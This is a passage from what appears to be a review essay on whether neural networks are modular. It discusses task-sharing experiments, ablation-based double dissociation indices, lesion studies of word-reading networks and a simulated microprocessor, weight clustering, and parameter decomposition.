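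Furuta and colleagues' results from mixed training fit this distinction. Addition and multiplication had helped each other through the network's body when trained in sequence. A network that learned addition, subtraction and multiplication together could still generalise on all three, but needed to train on a larger share of the possible pairs than a network learning one operation. Multiplication improved most slowly, perhaps because it needs a different embedding. These results are consistent with the learning-speed theory, in which sharing helps only if one pathway can serve every task.

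Other mixtures helped. A network given 30% of the pairs failed to learn a² + ab + b² alone, but did better when it also learned a² + b² and (a + b)². The hard expression is half the sum of the two easier ones, which may be why they supplied useful features. Adding (a + b)³ to the training data for two harder cubic expressions also raised accuracy on them, although accuracy levelled off below 100%.

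Similar tasks can also interfere with each other in people. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (Menghi, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), 54 people learned to predict whether a seed would grow. Growth depended on amounts of water and light for one kind of seed, and on a position on the screen for the other. Both sets of features were visible on every trial, and trials for the two kinds of seed alternated irregularly. Half of the participants had to learn the same underlying rule for both kinds, and the other half had to learn a different rule for each.

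The group with a common rule got 60.4% of answers correct during training, compared with 66.6% in the other group. By the later test, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and both groups were equally good at judging new examples. Magnetic recordings of brain activity suggested that people with a common rule represented the two tasks similarly at first and later separated them.

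Menghi and colleagues then trained artificial networks on versions of the two tasks, again mixed together, and varied how similar the inputs were.

| Inputs for the two tasks | Which networks learned faster |
|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions | No difference |
| Partly overlapping directions | Networks with different rules |
| Identical directions | Networks with the same rule |

When two tasks share the same inputs and the same rule, a network can ignore the task cue and treat them as one task. If the inputs only partly overlap, the network must still learn to ignore the features that belong to the other task. Menghi and colleagues found that networks had to move the two sets of features into perpendicular subspaces whether or not the rules matched, but did so more slowly when the rules matched. Similarity between the tasks therefore helped only when it was so complete that the network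 had no features to separate.

Menghi and colleagues contrast their result with work by Holton and colleagues, who trained people and networks on tasks in sequence. When the tasks were similar, both people and networks reused existing representations and learned the second task faster, but learning it interfered with their knowledge of the first. Menghi and colleagues suggest that the order of training explains the difference. Testing this would require training on the same pair of tasks under both schedules and measuring how fast the second task is learned and how much knowledge of the first remains.

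## The dispute over calling a network modular

Researchers can agree about what happens when they ablate parts of a network and still disagree about whether it is modular. The claim is testable only once they specify which functions should be separable, what counts as a part, and how selective the damage from ablating a part must be. For example, Yang and colleagues found few clusters of units in networks with tanh units, but Saha and colleagues found modules in such networks by not requiring each part to consist of whole units.

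### Units, rotations and linear maps

Saha and colleagues write the activity of a network's units as a list of numbers, h, and convert it into a new list of the same length, z = Qh. They divide z into a block for task A, a block for task B and a residual block for everything else. The matrix Q can be of three kinds, which define three levels of modularity:

- At the unit level, Q only reorders the units, so each block is a group of units.
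- At the orthogonal level, Q can also rotate the activity, so each block is a subspace perpendicular to the others.
- At the linear level, Q can be any invertible matrix, within a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others. The subspaces no longer have to be perpendicular.

Each level includes the one before it, so a network that is modular by units is also modular at the other two levels.

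A made-up network with two units shows what the linear level adds. Suppose it represents motion, m, along the direction (1, 0) and colour, k, along (0.6, 0.8). Its activity is then

h = (m + 0.6k, 0.8k)

or (2.6, 0.8) when m is 2 and k is 1. Setting the first unit to zero erases motion and leaves colour. But setting the second to zero leaves 2.6, which still mixes the two, and no rotation avoids this problem. A linear map can use m and k themselves as coordinates, so an experimenter can set either to zero without changing the other.

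Saha and colleagues learn Q for a recurrent network by training Q together with two linear readouts. One readout has to produce the answers to task A from A's block alone, and the other has to do the same for task B. Every 100 rounds they estimate how selectively the blocks can be ablated, and at the end they keep the version with the best estimate. The linear map starts from the rotation they have already learned.

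They then test the result on new trials. At every time step they set one block to zero, convert z back into the activity of the units, and let the network continue. Their double dissociation index is

DDI = max(min(Δ_A, Δ_B) − max(δ_A, δ_B), 0)

where Δ_A is the accuracy that task A loses when its own block is missing, and δ_A is what it loses when B's block is missing. The index is positive only if the smaller of the two intended losses exceeds the larger of the two side effects.

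The main comparison used the two tasks described earlier, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

| Parts ablated | DDI, softplus network | DDI, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Units chosen by a learned reordering | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
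| Subspaces found by a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network is the same in every row, so whether it is modular depends on the kind of part.

Scores from different tasks are hard to compare because the highest possible score depends partly on how accurate guessing is. In another experiment, tanh networks had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a context signal. Units and rotations gave scores near zero, but linear maps separated the tasks. Ablating the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion from 87.2% to 50.8% and on colour from 87.2% to 83.6%. Ablating the colour subspace lowered accuracy on colour to 55.8% and on motion to 84.6%. The index is the smaller intended loss minus the larger side effect, 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task, so even a perfect dissociation would score only about 0.37.

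### Whether a learned map can create the separation

A flexible enough map might produce a separation that the network doesn't have, just as a weight mask can build a circuit from random weights. Saha and colleagues tested this in ten of the motion-and-colour networks. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts, but in random directions, averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

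Two pairs of related tasks also failed to separate. In the first pair, the network chose the stronger of two stimuli, with or without a delay between them. In the second, it made the same choice with or without a second kind of stimulus to ignore. Neither pair scored above 0.06 in either kind of network, even with the most favourable settings for the linear map. This would be expected if both tasks in a pair use the same mechanism to compare the stimuli.

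A score near zero is weak evidence that no selective subspace exists. Each task has its own cue, so removing the direction that carries one cue might make the network fail only that task, even if both tasks share the later computation. The method searches for subspaces that contain the answers, so it could miss such a direction.

Even with all these controls, a critic could object that the linear level is too easy to meet. If a network represents two quantities along any two different directions, some invertible map will give each its own coordinate. The best reply is that the ablation lasts for the whole trial. Removing a subspace at every step alters all the later activity, and the network can still perform the other task only if it can do so without that subspace.

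The limit on stretching also matters because a map that stretches some directions far more than others can separate two directions that are almost identical. In image-recognition networks, Saha and colleagues found a few maps that stretched some directions roughly 10,000 times as much as others, but they also found clear separation with much less extreme maps.

### Representations that separate in vision and language models

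The results for image and language models come from a different test. For images, Saha and colleagues rendered photographs in the styles of many paintings. They trained a map to bring versions of the same scene together in a "content" block and different scenes in the same style together in a "style" block. They then took new images of 100 scenes, each in 100 styles, and checked which images were closest to each other in each block.

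In Swin-Base, an image-recognition transformer, an image's neighbours in the style block shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the content block did. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. Rotations gave ratios of 7.2 and 2.6, while reordering the units gave ratios close to 1, where 1 means no separation. ResNets separated content and style poorly even with the linear map.

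For language, they compared sentences with the same meaning and sentences with the same grammatical template. In GPT-2 XL and two smaller models, one block was better at finding paraphrases and the other at finding sentences with matching grammar. Many of the paraphrases share words with the original, which may explain part of the result for meaning.

Although the paper's abstract describes these functions as dissociating under ablation, the experiments only measured which sentences or images were close together. Saha and colleagues leave it to future work to remove the content block and check whether the model can still recognise objects. This test matters because in each of their motion-and-colour networks, a single direction accounted for 77% of the variance in motion strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. The image and language results therefore show that a linear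 map can separate two kinds of information, but they do not show functional modularity.

### Double dissociation without modules

Neuropsychologists have long used double dissociations to argue for modules in the mind. For example, one patient, CAV, could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while another, PW, could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Separate modules for the two kinds of word would explain this. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, obtained a similar pattern by damaging a network that pronounces words through their meaning and has no separate component for either kind.

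Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a network that had learned 40 words. Signals passed from the letters through ten hidden units to 98 features of meaning, and ten "clean-up" units helped the network settle on the right meaning. Damage to the connections from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the clean-up connections mainly impaired concrete words. Concrete words had more features of meaning, and the network relied more on the clean-up units to process them.

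Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is only about the word "module". The two sets of connections contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so damaging one set has different effects from damaging the other. The network has modules if a module is any part that an experimenter can disrupt separately, but not if a module has to be dedicated to one kind of word.

Plaut also found that random damage to either set of connections could produce either deficit, which this reply doesn't address. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, reproduced both deficits in a simpler network, in which letters connect directly to features of meaning. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually impaired abstract words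 more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the opposite. Damage to the connections among the features of meaning disproportionately impaired only concrete words, and the researchers interpret this as partial modularity.

Damage to a single set of connections can produce both deficits by chance. Suppose two tasks depend equally on the same connections, and random damage lowers performance on each by an average of 30 percentage points. The two losses vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Among 100 damaged copies of the network, the largest difference in each direction would be about 18 points. Anyone who saw only those two copies would report a double dissociation. Neurologists often have only one patient with each deficit, but researchers who study artificial networks can repeat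 the damage and report the average.

Small networks make this problem worse, because a single unit can have a large effect. Bullinaria and Chater found that apparent double dissociations turned into one-way dissociations as they enlarged their networks. Bullinaria recommends using tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. But he also found that even in large networks, damage spread over the whole network could produce a genuine double dissociation between common words with irregular patterns and rare words with regular ones, because frequency and regularity both protect a word from damage.

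Different amounts of damage to a single resource can also look like a double dissociation. Suppose light damage lowers a network's score by 10 points on task A and 40 on task B, while heavy damage lowers it by 80 and 60. If both scores started at 100%, the lightly damaged network does better on A than on B (90% versus 60%), and the heavily damaged one does better on B than on A (40% versus 20%). Saha and colleagues avoid this mistake by using an index that compares the smaller intended loss with the larger side effect. Here those are 40 and 60 points, so the index is zero.

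Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, argues that none of these counterexamples should discredit the method, because a double dissociation was never supposed to prove that modules exist. It supports the existence of modules only if they explain the evidence better than the alternatives do. Davies also notes that Hans-Lukas Teuber's original 1955 definition required the two patients to have damage in different places, a condition that cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped. Experiments on artificial networks can meet Teuber's condition, since the experimenter chooses what to damage.

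Chater likewise rejects double dissociation as a general rule for inferring modules, but points out that even a one-way dissociation can rule out models that can't reproduce it. *Commentary on Thomas* raises a different concern, that the usual inference relies on categories the experimenter defined. This concern applies to language models too, since two sets of prompts may dissociate because they differ in a way the researcher didn't intend.

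### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a device that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in early home computers. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game.

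A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and another needed only for Space Invaders would form a double dissociation by the usual logic, even though no transistor is specialised for a game. Each belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that one game happens to need and another doesn't. Jonas and Kording call the finding that some transistors are needed for only one game "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would extend to other games.

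The ablations show which transistors each game depends on, but it is a mistake to conclude that a part needed for only one task has that task as its job. Functional modularity, in the sense that tasks can be disrupted separately, doesn't require parts with such jobs. The chip's games are partly separable even though nobody designed a part for any of them.

Jonas and Kording suggest that the results might have been more meaningful if the chip had repeatedly performed one mathematical operation. Two-digit addition is closer to this than answering science questions, so a researcher can learn more about what a part does from a selective ablation when the task is addition.

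*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* criticises damaging one element at a time. Because elements interact, even damaging every element in turn may give a poor picture of what each contributes. Some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary might matter when another is also missing. Testing every pair would take about 6.2 million lesions, and testing larger combinations quickly becomes impractical.

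### Clusters in the connections

Researchers can also look for modules in the connections without choosing any functions beforehand. An algorithm treats the network as a graph, with units as points and connections as links, and divides the units into groups with strong links inside and weak links between. The algorithm will divide any network, so researchers need to compare the result with random networks. Filan and colleagues reported in 2020 that trained networks were often more clustered than the same networks with their weights shuffled.

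Csordás and colleagues objected that clusters of units may not correspond to functions. Béna and Goodman found that even sharply separated modules often failed to specialise. Clustering can also miss functional parts of a network. For example, in a tanh network whose tasks use separate subspaces but the same units, no grouping of the units matches the tasks.

The strength of a connection can change without changing what the network computes. Suppose a ReLU unit has an incoming connection of strength 0.5 from one group and an outgoing connection of strength 2 to another. Multiplying everything that enters the unit by 10, including its bias, and dividing everything that leaves it by 10 gives strengths of 5 and 0.2. The network's outputs stay the same, but the unit now seems to belong with the first group instead of the second. A clustering result therefore depends on how the researcher scales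 the weights. Researchers would still need to ablate the clusters to find out what they do.

### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Clustering assigns each unit to one group, and a weight mask either keeps a connection or removes it. Neither can divide the strength of a single connection between two mechanisms. Suppose two inputs, a and b, feed two units:

u₁ = 3a + b

u₂ = a + 3b

One mechanism could send 2(a + b) to both units, while another sends a − b to the first unit and b − a to the second. Their outputs add up to exactly the original activities. Both mechanisms use all four connections, so removing any one of them would disrupt both mechanisms.

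*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that looks for such mechanisms. It splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. The components should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

The last requirement matters because the same weights can be split in many ways. In the example, one component could instead carry everything that comes from a, and the other everything from b. This second split needs only one component per input if the data always contain either a alone or b alone. The first split needs only one per input if a and b are always either equal or opposite. What counts as a mechanism therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

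This method could make claims about sharing more precise. Two tasks might use the same connections but need different components, in which case they don't share a mechanism. If they need the same component, the case for reuse is stronger, though an experimenter would still have to check that the component has the same effect in both tasks. Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks, so their study doesn't show how much of the overlap between tasks in a language model would disappear if the model were split this way.

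### Modules or reuse as the default

According to Anderson's theory of neural reuse, researchers should expect a part to serve several tasks, rather than act as a dedicated module, until the evidence shows otherwise.

*From Action to Cognition* argues that reuse is compatible with evidence from brain damage, because a region can be necessary for one function and also contribute to others. It adds that studies of brain damage have mainly identified the components of a mental ability, without showing that each component has its own brain area. On this reading, Fodor too argued for functional modules and didn't require each one to occupy a single well-defined region.

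The two views disagree only about whether a module is dedicated to a task or to an operation. In the common-sum layout, tasks A and B share the adding units, but addition and parity remain separable. Someone looking for a module for each task would conclude that A and B have no modules of their own, while someone looking for a module for each operation would find an adder and a parity detector. The views lead to different predictions when two tasks need the same operation, which a network could either duplicate or reuse.

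Researchers have found both shared and separate circuits. The two sums in the double-addition experiment used mostly separate connections, while Llama-3.1-8B used the same neurons for months and ordinary sums. Neither arrangement is therefore a safe assumption for artificial networks, and the result for one pair of tasks may not hold for another.

Modularity can also be a matter of degree. Csordás and colleagues treat specialisation and reuse as continuous quantities. Davies describes the modules of cognitive neuropsychology as only "somewhat independent" components, which need not have the features on Fodor's list. According to Bullinaria, the psychologist Max Coltheart used a definition of modularity that requires none of the three features usually associated with Fodor: being hard-wired, innate and informationally encapsulated. Bullinaria suggests that researchers would cause less confusion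 if they avoided the word and described what their networks do.

In the motion-and-colour networks, such a description has to include the residual block as well as the two selective subspaces, because ablating that block lowered accuracy on both tasks from about 87% to about 72%. Either ability can be removed with little effect on the other, but both also depend on activity outside the two subspaces.
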